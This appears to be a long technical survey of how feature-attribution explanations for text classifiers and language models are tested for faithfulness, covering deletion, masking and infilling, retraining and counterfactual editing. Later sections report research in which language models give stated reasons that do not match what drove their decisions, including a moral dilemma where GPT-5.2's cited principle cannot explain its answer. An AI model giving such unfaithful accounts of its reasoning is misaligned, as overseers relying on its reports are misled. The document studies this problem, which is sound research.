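Someone auditing a classifier for bias usually wants to know how it treats a group's name across many texts. The sufficiency score over neutral contexts comes closest to measuring this. It also needs only the classifier's decisions, so an outsider can calculate it for a service that doesn't reveal probabilities. The single-text version amounts to submitting "Muslims" as a complete comment, which is a quick first check, but people rarely post one-word comments. Comprehensiveness is less helpful here, because a rationale that includes the group's name may score well only because of its other words.

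A developer investigating one wrong prediction can start with leave-one-out scores, which require running the classifier only once per word and once on the full text. A score near zero doesn't rule a word out, because other words may carry the same information, so the next step is to delete groups of words. The developer can choose these groups without an attribution method. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about documents, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. This single deletion per example showed that the model often ignored the question. To find out whether a fault in one text also affects similar texts, the developer needs a context distribution.

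Erasure scores have an advantage for comparing explanation methods because they apply to explanations directly. With necessity scores, a researcher has to decide how to judge a whole explanation from the scores of individual words. Mothilal and Tan tested the top three features both separately and together. Changing all three at once altered the prediction more often, as joint necessity would suggest, but it still failed for some inputs when the programs had to find several different changes.

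Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only if both methods make the same choices, including how to define a feature's absence. They also recommend using several quality measures and reporting where the results differ, because a method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. Given the circularity, at least one measure should rely on something that none of the competing methods uses, such as planted clues.

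## Deleting, masking or replacing the word

Causal scores and erasure scores both depend on whether the experimenter deletes the word, replaces it with a mask symbol or replaces it with other text. Deleting or masking often produces a text unlike any in the training data, known as an out-of-distribution input. If the classifier's confidence then falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar form of the text rather than the loss of the word.

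### Why unfamiliar texts are a problem

The usual objection, which Sara Hooker and colleagues made in 2019, is that nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from the lost information and how much from the input being unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They concede that a single trained model's response is unambiguous, because replacing the word did change the output. A model trained on such texts would be a different model and might respond differently.

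Their own argument concerns what people take an explanation to mean:

1. People expect importance scores to reflect what the model has learned from its data about which words are evidence for which label.
2. The data can teach the model how to respond only to the kinds of text they contain.
3. On other kinds of text, the response depends heavily on factors such as the random numbers the network started from, the order of the training examples and the settings the developer chose.
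4. Scores based on texts with holes in them therefore partly reflect these factors, which people do not expect to influence an explanation.

Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. The argument also applies to comprehensiveness and erasure sufficiency, because they rely on the same altered texts.

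The clearest example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, the experimenter replaces the word with a mask symbol. This always leaves the same text, a lone mask, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that mask. The training data contained no masks, so it did not determine this output. If the model gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask 0.90, the word's score is the difference, 0.05. If a different random start had given the mask 0.10, the same word would score 0.85.

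This example is extreme because none of the original text is left. Masking one word in a 20-word review leaves 19 familiar words, which makes the third step of the argument much weaker. Hase and colleagues leave to later research how the random start and similar factors influence explanations.

### Five ways of removing words

They did measure how well classifiers cope with different kinds of hole. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, SNLI (short sentence pairs) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, in five ways:

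- **Deletion** cuts the words out and closes the gaps.
- **A mask symbol** takes the place of each word.
- **Zeros** replace the list of numbers that represents each word.
- **Attention masking** makes the rest of the network ignore the words, while the other words keep their positions.
- **Marginalising** has a language model fill the gaps in several ways and averages the classifier's outputs.

Hase and colleagues remove the same proportion of words each time, so they treat a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered texts are less familiar to the classifier. Accuracy fell least with mask symbols and attention masking. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. With marginalising, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method.

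That last result is odd, because marginalising is the only one of the five methods that produces ordinary-looking sentences. The set-up may explain part of the gap. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed words from each text in ten random ways and took the majority label, which tends to cancel out errors. Marginalising was too slow for this, so they ran it only once per text.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. When 80% of a film review is missing, the language model has to generate most of the text, and it may write a complaint where the reviewer had written praise. The classifier can classify the new text correctly and still be marked wrong, because its label doesn't match the original review's.

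### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as whole ones. They add a second copy of every text, with the same label, that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. A copy of a favourable review may no longer contain any praise, but the classifier can still learn to make the best guess from the words that remain.

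This extra training improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

It also changed the explanation scores. The table compares LIME with two methods that search directly for the set of words with the best score. Random search tries random sets and keeps the best one. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets and keeps any swap of words that improves the score. Each of the three methods could run the classifier about 1,000 times.

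| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness | With extra training | Erasure sufficiency | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| SNLI, random search | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| SNLI, parallel local search | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| BoolQ, random search | 0.56 | 0.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| BoolQ, parallel local search | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

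Comprehensiveness fell in every row, including by 0.24 for random search on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues explain that when a classifier has never learned to handle incomplete texts, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the probability to 0 or 1. They argue that better explanation scores are not a good reason to prefer ordinary classifiers.

Random search beat LIME on erasure sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 0.215. Random search tests every candidate with the same measure used to evaluate the final choice, and LIME does not, so this result does not mean that LIME is worse than picking words at random. In a 24-word text there are only 276 ways to keep two words, so 1,000 random attempts will cover nearly all of them. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of the ten comparisons.

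The extra training has another drawback. As Hase and colleagues concede, the retrained classifier is a different model, so explanations of it may not apply to the original. A developer can deploy the retrained version instead, but an auditor may need to explain a classifier already in use. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, raise this objection to F-Fidelity, a newer method that also adapts the model to altered inputs. In their view, F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle such inputs, while an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model as deployed.

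### Averaging over likely words

Input marginalisation, the method that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves the classifier alone and changes the texts. It replaces a word with each of the words that BERT considers possible in that position, and weights the classifier's outputs by how likely BERT finds each one:

p(y | x without i) = the sum, over every word w, of p(w | the rest of x) × p(y | x with w at position i)

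Here y is the predicted label, x is the text and i is the position of the word. The word's score is

log-odds of p(y | x) − log-odds of p(y | x without i)

where the log-odds of a probability p is log₂(p/(1 − p)). BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, but skipping those with a likelihood below 0.00001 leaves an average of 791 per position and hardly changes the scores.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier gives a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol, which stands for empty space, lowers the probability to 0.890. The comma's score, measured as the drop in log-odds, is about 2.5, although the comma has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion. Replacing the comma with "a" gives a probability of 0.977 and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns these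 words likelihoods of only 0.009 and 0.002. If the comma itself accounts for the remaining 0.989, the average probability weighted by these likelihoods is 0.978, and the comma's score falls to about 0.07.

Across 500 explanations, words that people had marked as neutral scored an average of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. The choice of language model affects these scores. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "movie" in one review fell from 0.631 to 0.321.

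The comma's low score is correct, but the method produces it mostly by putting the comma back. *Double Trouble* shows that a predictable word can also score near zero when it does matter. A favourable review describes a film as "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979 in its position and "stone" 0.976, so both words score near zero. They still scored near zero each of the three times the researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random numbers.

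This follows from the formula. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of 0.98, the weighted average can't be lower than 0.98 times the original probability, so the probability can't fall by more than 0.02, however much the classifier relies on the word. The limit is looser in log-odds, where a fall from 0.9999 to 0.98 is large. A predictable word can therefore still get a high score if the classifier is very confident.

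The insensitivity is also only partial. On SST-2, randomising the final layer changed the sign of 62% of input marginalisation scores and 71% of leave-one-out scores.

According to *Double Trouble*, excluding the original word from the average would not solve the problem. In "stepping stone", the alternatives to "stepping" are extremely unlikely, so using them would create the strange text the method is meant to avoid.

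### Each method wins its own test

Kim and colleagues reported evidence that input marginalisation was better than erasure. They replaced the highest-scoring words of each text one by one, up to 20% of the text, and averaged the probability of the original label over these replacements. A lower average is better because it means the method found words that mattered. Input marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for the unknown-word symbol.

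But the test used BERT to replace the words, just as input marginalisation does. *Double Trouble* repeated it with ordinary leave-one-out scores, which Kim and colleagues had not included, and added a version of the test that deletes the words:

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2 | BERT replacement | 0.492 | 0.507 |
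| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI | BERT replacement | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. On e-SNLI, input marginalisation is far behind in one test and clearly ahead in the other. The same bias affects comprehensiveness and erasure sufficiency.

### Retraining as a neutral test

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter removes the highest-scoring words from every training and test text, then trains a new classifier on the incomplete training texts, so that incomplete texts are familiar to it, and measures its accuracy on the incomplete test texts. If the attribution method found the informative words, the new classifier should do badly.

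*Double Trouble* applied this test to SST-2, where accuracy on complete texts was 92.6%. The table shows the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers, and lower accuracy is better.

| Source of the scores | 10% of words deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 74.6% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| Input marginalisation | 76.2% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| LIME | 75.5% | 75.3% | 77.5% |
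| LIME with BERT replacement | 74.0% | 72.2% | 70.8% |
| Random | 89.2% | 87.8% | 85.6% |

Leave-one-out and input marginalisation perform almost equally well, and both do far better than random. The researchers also ran a version in which BERT replaced the words, making six comparisons between the two methods. Only one showed a statistically significant difference, in favour of leave-one-out (p = 0.037). If the methods were equally good, six comparisons would still produce at least one p-value that low about a fifth of the time.

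Realistic replacements did improve LIME's results in all nine comparisons, probably because LIME removes about half of the words at a time, which does much more damage to a text than deleting one word. Removing that many words lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 points, while deleting a single word lowered it by only 1 to 5 points, depending on the dataset.

*Double Trouble* concludes that one missing word does too little damage to make realistic replacements necessary. This conclusion may be premature, because accuracy reflects only changes in the predicted label. When a padding symbol replaced the comma in "clearly, great fun", the label stayed positive but its probability fell by 0.089, and leave-one-out scores measure such falls.

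Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it can't show whether the explanation of one prediction is faithful. It also tests new classifiers instead of the one that produced the scores. The results for LIME are another reason for caution, because accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5% as deletion increased from 20% to 30%, when it should have fallen. The retrained classifiers may have learned to use the pattern of missing words as a clue.

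### The hate speech scores with masks

Balkır and colleagues also tried using BERT to generate replacements when computing their necessity and sufficiency scores, but it kept producing the same few common words. Forcing more variety made the text disfluent, so they chose GPT-2.

They objected to mask symbols for two reasons. Only some models have such a symbol, so the method would no longer work on every classifier. Also, BERT's original training includes masks but its further training to detect hate speech does not, so a masked sentence may be unfamiliar to the finished classifier.

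To find out how much the choice matters, they recalculated the scores with a mask symbol in place of each chosen token, keeping the number and positions of the changes the same. The table shows the necessity of each group's name:

| Classifier | "women", infills | "women", masks | "Muslims", infills | "Muslims", masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta2018-hate | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Founta2018-abuse | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
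| Davidson2017-hate | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Davidson2017-abuse | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Vidgen2021-hate | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Vidgen2021-abuse | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Necessity fell in all 12 cases, by an average of 0.20. For "women" in Founta2018-abuse, it fell from 0.54 to 0.19. Taken literally, these two scores describe different classifiers, one whose label changes about half the time when the word is changed and another whose label changes less than a fifth of the time.

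The order of the scores changed much less. The rank correlation between the two sets of necessity scores, calculated from the published averages, is 0.90. Founta2018-abuse still has the lowest necessity for both words, and Vidgen2021-hate still has the highest. The group's name is still less necessary for the abuse classifier in five of the six comparisons, with the same exception as before. Comparisons between classifiers are therefore more reliable than the values themselves, provided every score comes from the same kind of replacement.

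A toy classifier shows how the level can change while the order stays the same. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word and flags any text with a total of at least 2. "Hate" has a weight of 2, "women" 1 and "I" 0, so "I hate women" totals 3. A mask has a weight of 0, while typical wording from a harmless comment has a weight of −1, because it counts as evidence against hate speech.

| Word replaced | Total with a mask | Total with harmless wording |
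|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 1 (not flagged) | 0 (not flagged) |
| "women" | 2 (flagged) | 1 (not flagged) |
| "I" | 3 (flagged) | 2 (flagged) |

The harmless wording lowers every total by one point more than the mask does, which is enough to make "women" necessary. The three totals have the same order in both columns.

Sufficiency hardly changed. Ten of the 12 values are identical to two decimal places, and the other two differ by 0.01. For Founta2018-abuse, for example, the sufficiency of "women" is 0.34 either way. So close a match is hard to explain, which makes it less convincing as evidence that the choice of replacement doesn't affect sufficiency. A row of masks around "women" differs greatly from a sentence about living with two women, and random variation alone would be expected to cause some disagreement. Balkır and colleagues do not comment on the match. Both calculations may have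 used the same altered texts for sufficiency, which someone could check by rerunning the code.

Balkır and colleagues suggest using masks when speed matters more than readable altered texts, or as a quick way to choose which words to test with the slower method.

### Replacements written for the opposite label

An infilling model trained only on neutral comments is less likely to put back a word associated with the "hateful" label, such as an insult. This addresses only one cause of the problem with input marginalisation. The word "stone" makes "stepping" predictable in both good and bad reviews, so a model trained only on unfavourable reviews would still fill in "stepping", leaving little chance to detect the word's effect on the classifier.

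As in the toy classifier, the new bias makes every word appear more necessary the more strongly the infilling model favours the opposite label.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, make deliberate use of this effect. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. The test works as follows:

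1. Blank out the 10% of words that an attribution method scores highest.
2. Tell the editor to fill the gaps in a way that fits the opposite label.
3. If the classifier's label does not change, blank out another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

On this view, a method is more faithful if the editor can change the label using fewer of the words the method chose. For a model trained on film reviews, the editor needed 33.5% of the words when a simple gradient method chose them and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. SHAP (44.1%) was barely better than random, and integrated gradients (45.7%) was slightly worse.

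Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may learn a shortcut that the classifier relies on. If one out-of-place word changes the label wherever it appears, the editor can put it in any gap. The test would then show that the classifier is easy to fool, but would not distinguish good attributions from bad ones.

### Tests on larger language models

Masks worked well in Hase and colleagues' experiments partly because BERT and RoBERTa learned to read them. Most current language models learn by predicting the next token and have no such experience. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the consequences with Gemma-2b, a model from Google with two billion parameters. They counted an altered review as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original reviews. The table shows the share of such reviews after different replacements for the words with the highest leave-one-out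 scores:

| Replacement | Gemma trained on the reviews | General-purpose Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Text from three editors | 0.9–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Attention masking | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Mask symbol | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Unknown-word symbol | 1.8% | 97.3% |

The general-purpose model, which follows instructions and had no special training on reviews, treated almost every masked text as strange. When the researchers used this model to rank attribution methods, the rankings agreed closely across the three editors but poorly across the other replacements. But the editors were all trained on the same task in the same way, so some of their agreement may come from similarities in how they edit.

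For the model trained on the reviews, the problem seems to vanish, and all the replacements gave similar rankings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh infer that specialised models are more resilient, but they also cite evidence that such training makes a model worse at detecting unusual language. A low figure may therefore mean that the model no longer detects the change to the text, rather than that it handles the change sensibly.

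In *ICE*, the broadest recent comparison for text, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest in each text and either deleted the rest or replaced them with random words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that gave away the label. The win rate is how often the kept words preserved more of the prediction than random words from the same text did, so a win rate of 50% means that the explanation is no better than chance.

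The comparison with random words controls for the damage that removal itself does to a text, since removing random words does much the same damage. If a classifier reacts badly to any text with most of its words missing, it does so for both sets of words, and the win rate does not rise. The comparison also identifies explanations that are worse than chance. With deletion, this happened in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, mostly with gradient scores, which often ranked words such as "a" highest.

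The choice between deletion and substitution sometimes reversed the verdict. These are win rates for attention scores:

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews (IMDB) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention scores look very good with deletion but worse than chance with substitution. On long reviews, substitution gives the higher figure for most models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little of its structure. Such large gaps are unusual, though. On short texts, the median gap between the two methods was 1.7 points, and their results fell on opposite sides of Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons.

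In a small test with GPT-2, mask symbols did much worse than either of the other methods. Attention scores had a win rate of about 60% when words were deleted and 13% when they were replaced with mask symbols. The ranking of methods that Hase and colleagues found for BERT therefore can't be relied on for models like GPT-2.

Basu and Chakraborty describe their substitutes as a way to stay close to the training data, but this is true only of the individual words. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive", the result of deletion. The model gave the positive label a probability of 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 after deletion and 0.61 after substitution. The difference between 0.72 and 0.61 might come from the extra words, the broken grammar or both.

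Other researchers use attention masking, which leaves the text unchanged. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does so because deletion shifts the positions of the remaining tokens and requires tokenizing the text again. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, calls attention masking the most principled choice, after finding that the ranking of its two best explanation methods depended on which replacement was used. Yet 63% of texts were strange to the general-purpose Gemma after attention masking, about twice as many as after deletion.

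Research on images suggests that no replacement will be best in every respect. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacements that removed the most information from an image also made it unfamiliar to the model fastest. Text involves a similar trade-off. BERT's replacements look natural but often restore the original word, while a mask removes the word completely but leaves a text that few models have learned to handle.

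Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for at least two kinds of replacement, with a comparison to random words, and treating any gap between the replacements' results as uncertainty about the explanation. For Qwen on sentence pairs, the two results differ by 0.2 points, so the choice of replacement doesn't change the conclusion. But for Llama 3.2 on the same dataset, a researcher who tried only deletion would have reported one of the best results in the study.

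## Testing the reasons that language models give

Large language models can classify texts and give reasons for their decisions. For example, a model might rate a prompt as dangerous and give as its reason that the prompt asks for illegal advice. But the model generated that reason as more text, and the request for illegal advice may have had no effect on the rating.

Necessity and sufficiency turn "I decided this because of X" into two claims that an experiment can check:

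- **Necessity:** if X changes and everything else stays the same, the decision will change.
- **Sufficiency:** if X stays and the other details disappear, the decision will stay the same.

### Two tasks and two formulas

Pawar and colleagues ran both tests on two synthetic tasks with 100 cases each:

| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A client profile with 18 details | An ordinary request plus three or four risky passages |
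| Decision | One of 13 financial advisors | A risk score from 1 to 5 |
| Necessity test | Replace one detail with a very different value | Delete one risky passage |
| Sufficiency test | Replace the other 17 details with "[UNKNOWN]" | Delete the other risky passages |

They count eight models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Each model made a decision and ranked the three factors that had influenced it most. The scores for a factor f are:

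- **PN(f)** = trials in which the decision changes when f changes ÷ valid trials
- **PS(f)** = trials in which the decision stays the same when f remains and the others go ÷ valid trials

Each altered input had three trials. Suppose a model recommends advisor 4 and cites the client's age. If it recommends advisors 7, 4 and 7 after the age changes, PN is 2/3. If it recommends 4, 9 and 9 when given only the age, PS is 1/3.

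The three trials repeat the same altered input, so they measure randomness in the model's answers, not the effect of different contexts. In this respect, the scores are closer to a single-text erasure test than to the averages that Balkır and colleagues calculated. The sufficiency formula also doesn't subtract a baseline, so if a model would recommend advisor 4 even for a blank profile, every detail would look sufficient.

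### Stated order and measured influence

The models' rankings agreed only partly with the measurements:

| Average over the eight models | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Uncited factor beats weakest cited one, necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Uncited factor beats weakest cited one, sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

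With three factors and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and random orders average 0. The stated order therefore carries some information, but a reader can't rely on it in a single case. The correlations also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. For prompt risk, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Haiku 4.5.

Omissions are hard to compare across the two tasks, because an advisor profile has 15 uncited details while a risky prompt usually has at most one uncited passage. The advisor figures also compare the highest of the 15 uncited scores with the lowest of the three cited ones. Since each score comes from three trials, some uncited details will score highly by luck.

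The models do better in a comparison of whole sets. The three cited details had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited details. Matching the uncited details is a respectable result because Pawar and colleagues picked them by their scores. It also means that the models often left out details about as influential as the ones they named.

In the risk task, the models cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safeguards) more often than any other category present in a prompt. By both measures, harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the score more than jailbreak attempts did. Someone who monitored the system by counting its stated reasons would misjudge which risks most affected its ratings.

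Choosing the right factors and putting them in the right order proved to be separate skills. For advisor choice, Opus 4.6 left out a more necessary detail in 51% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 64%, but Sonnet's order agreed better with the necessity scores (0.571 against 0.181). More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with the choice of factors more consistently than with their order:

| Reasoning effort | More sufficient factor omitted, advisor choice | More sufficient factor omitted, prompt risk | Correlation with necessity, advisor choice |
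|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 |

### How much the substitute matters

Pawar and colleagues repeated part of the advisor experiment with Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, replacing details with "[UNKNOWN]" instead of contrasting values. Average necessity for the first, second and third cited details was 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 with contrasting values, and 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 with "[UNKNOWN]". As with masks and infills in hate speech classifiers, the type of replacement affected the level of the scores but not their order.

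In the risk task, the researchers replaced a passage with another expression of the same kind of risk. A model that responds to the kind of risk should give the same score, but the score changed in about 31% of trials for the first and third cited factors and 33% for the second. Substituting a contrasting passage changed the score in 71% of trials for the first factor. A necessity score near 0.3 in this task may therefore reflect little more than sensitivity to wording.

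*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a general objection to testing stated reasons by altering the input, because removing a comma can be enough to change a language model's output. It adds that asking for an explanation can affect the decision, so the explained decision may differ from the one the model would have made without the question.

### One ranking for two questions

The prompts in this experiment instructed each model to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it, and then to give a single ranking. For advisor choice, the necessity and sufficiency rankings differ so much that one ranking could not match both well. Some of the disagreement in the results therefore comes from requesting a single ranking, and would remain even if a model had perfect information about its own behaviour.

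The risk task is also scored strictly, since any change in the score counts as a different decision. A fall from 5 to 4 therefore affects necessity as much as a fall from 5 to 1. Sufficiency requires the model to return exactly the original score. The third cited factor met this requirement in only about 4% of trials, but a moderator may still want to see a prompt whose score drops from 5 to 4.

The models had to choose their reasons from fixed lists of 18 client details or eight risk categories because free wording made the answers too unstable to test. When the researchers asked again about the same input, 93% of the freely worded reasons for advisor choice changed, compared with 24% when the names were fixed. Many of the changes in the freely worded reasons were probably paraphrases. Fixed names avoid paraphrases, but they also show the model which factors are available, unlike an ordinary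 user's request for an explanation.

These factors are whole fields and passages, which an experimenter can remove cleanly. The results don't show whether a model can name the individual words that drove a decision.

### Asking the model to change its own decision

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama and Qwen models classify film reviews and sentence pairs. Each model then made the smallest edit that it predicted would reverse its own label, and classified the edited text. The share of edits that reversed the label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

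This is a necessity test in which the model picks both the words and their replacements. A successful edit shows that the change was enough to reverse the label, but not that the original words would be necessary under ordinary replacements, because the model can also reverse the label by adding a strong new phrase.

When the models had to name the key evidence before editing it, their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but reversed the label less often. The extra step made the explanations more plausible to human readers but less faithful to the model.

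A stated reason can also be useful without naming the strongest factors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's decisions on similar cases. Their measure is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.06/0.30, or 0.20. With other language models as the observers, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when the other models were stronger.

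Mayne and colleagues object to tests that change one factor at a time, because such tests miss the combined effects of factors. They instead use similar cases from real datasets, which differ in up to two features. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the measured benefit of explanations depends on how researchers construct the altered cases.

Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was the same in both cases, so it can't have determined the answer.

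### Erasure measures for models that write

Attribution methods offer a way to explain a language model without asking it, but the usual erasure measures need a predicted class. A generative model instead gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, therefore measure how far the whole set of probabilities moves when part of the input disappears. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and at most 1:

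D = √(½ × the sum over all tokens of (√p − √p′)²)

Here p is a token's probability with the full input and p′ its probability with the altered input. For classification, they apply the test at the word that states the label, such as "Positive". For longer answers, they apply it at every fifth token and average the results.

The alteration is a version of Zhao and Aletras's soft erasure in which each token stays or disappears as a whole, with its attribution score as the probability. The two measures are:

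- **Soft sufficiency** = (D for a blank input − D for the kept tokens) ÷ D for a blank input, with negative values set to zero.
- **Soft comprehensiveness** = D after removing tokens ÷ D for a blank input.

Higher is better for both, but as with the earlier soft measures, an attribution method can do well simply by giving high scores overall.

Huang and Chan therefore fix the average share of tokens kept, which they call π. They raise every score to the same power, α, chosen so that the new scores average π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09 keep 1.4 of four tokens on average. With α equal to 1/2, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which keep 2.2. The tokens' ranking by score stays the same. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

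The table shows soft sufficiency for a Llama model on film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method, which combines attention with gradients.

| Source of the scores | Average words kept | Original measure | Measure with π controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |

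The original measure favoured spread-out scores with a high average, and even random scores beat attention and integrated gradients. Tests that use only the order of the tokens have the opposite bias, because a little noise can reorder tokens when many have similar scores. One such test restores tokens in order of importance, and lower results are better. With Llama, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.175, six other methods averaged between 0.142 and 0.153, and random scores averaged 0.213.

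Controlling π makes the comparison fairer, but random scores still come second in the table, and with a Mistral model they had the best average comprehensiveness over five datasets (0.548, compared with 0.491 for Grad-ELLM). Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on evidence spread widely across the text. Alternatively, the measure may still reward something other than faithfulness. With a larger Llama model (70 billion parameters), however, random scores came last on sufficiency, so the problem may depend on the model.

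### Borrowing an explanation from another model

Gradients and attention are available only for models whose internals are open. An auditor of a closed model might explain an open one instead, assuming that the two work alike. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. They removed one sentence or one word at a time from yes-or-no questions with a supporting passage, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer.

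They then measured how well one model's leave-one-out scores predicted another's, using r², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains:

| Agreement between two models (median r²) | Sentences removed | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with their confidence | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.451 | 0.168 |

Explanations transfer moderately well between models for sentences and poorly for single words. Noise alone doesn't explain the sentence result, since shuffling the scores gave 0.175 and repeating the measurements on the same model gave at least 0.913. In the open models, removing a word changed the internal representations by similar amounts, but the directions of those changes relative to the answer were almost unrelated. Removing a single word also tends to have a small effect, which chance differences between models can easily obscure.

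The gap between the models' agreement on answers and their agreement on explanations comes partly from pooling "true" and "false" questions. Two models that both separate true statements from false ones will have correlated answers even if their confidence otherwise varies independently. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", agreement was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for sentence scores. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at "true" questions that both models got right, agreement was higher for sentence scores (0.559) than for answers (0.214).

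Transfer works best when the evidence is concentrated in one sentence. Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of the cases where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, and in 47% of the others. Guessing would succeed 29% of the time. Attention was not a useful substitute for leave-one-out scores, because it explained only about 0.2% of their variation, even though attention patterns were very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904).

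Results from an open model are therefore poor evidence of which word mattered to a closed one. The study could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers return no probabilities. For such models, tests that count changed decisions are more practical.

### Reasons as parts of an argument

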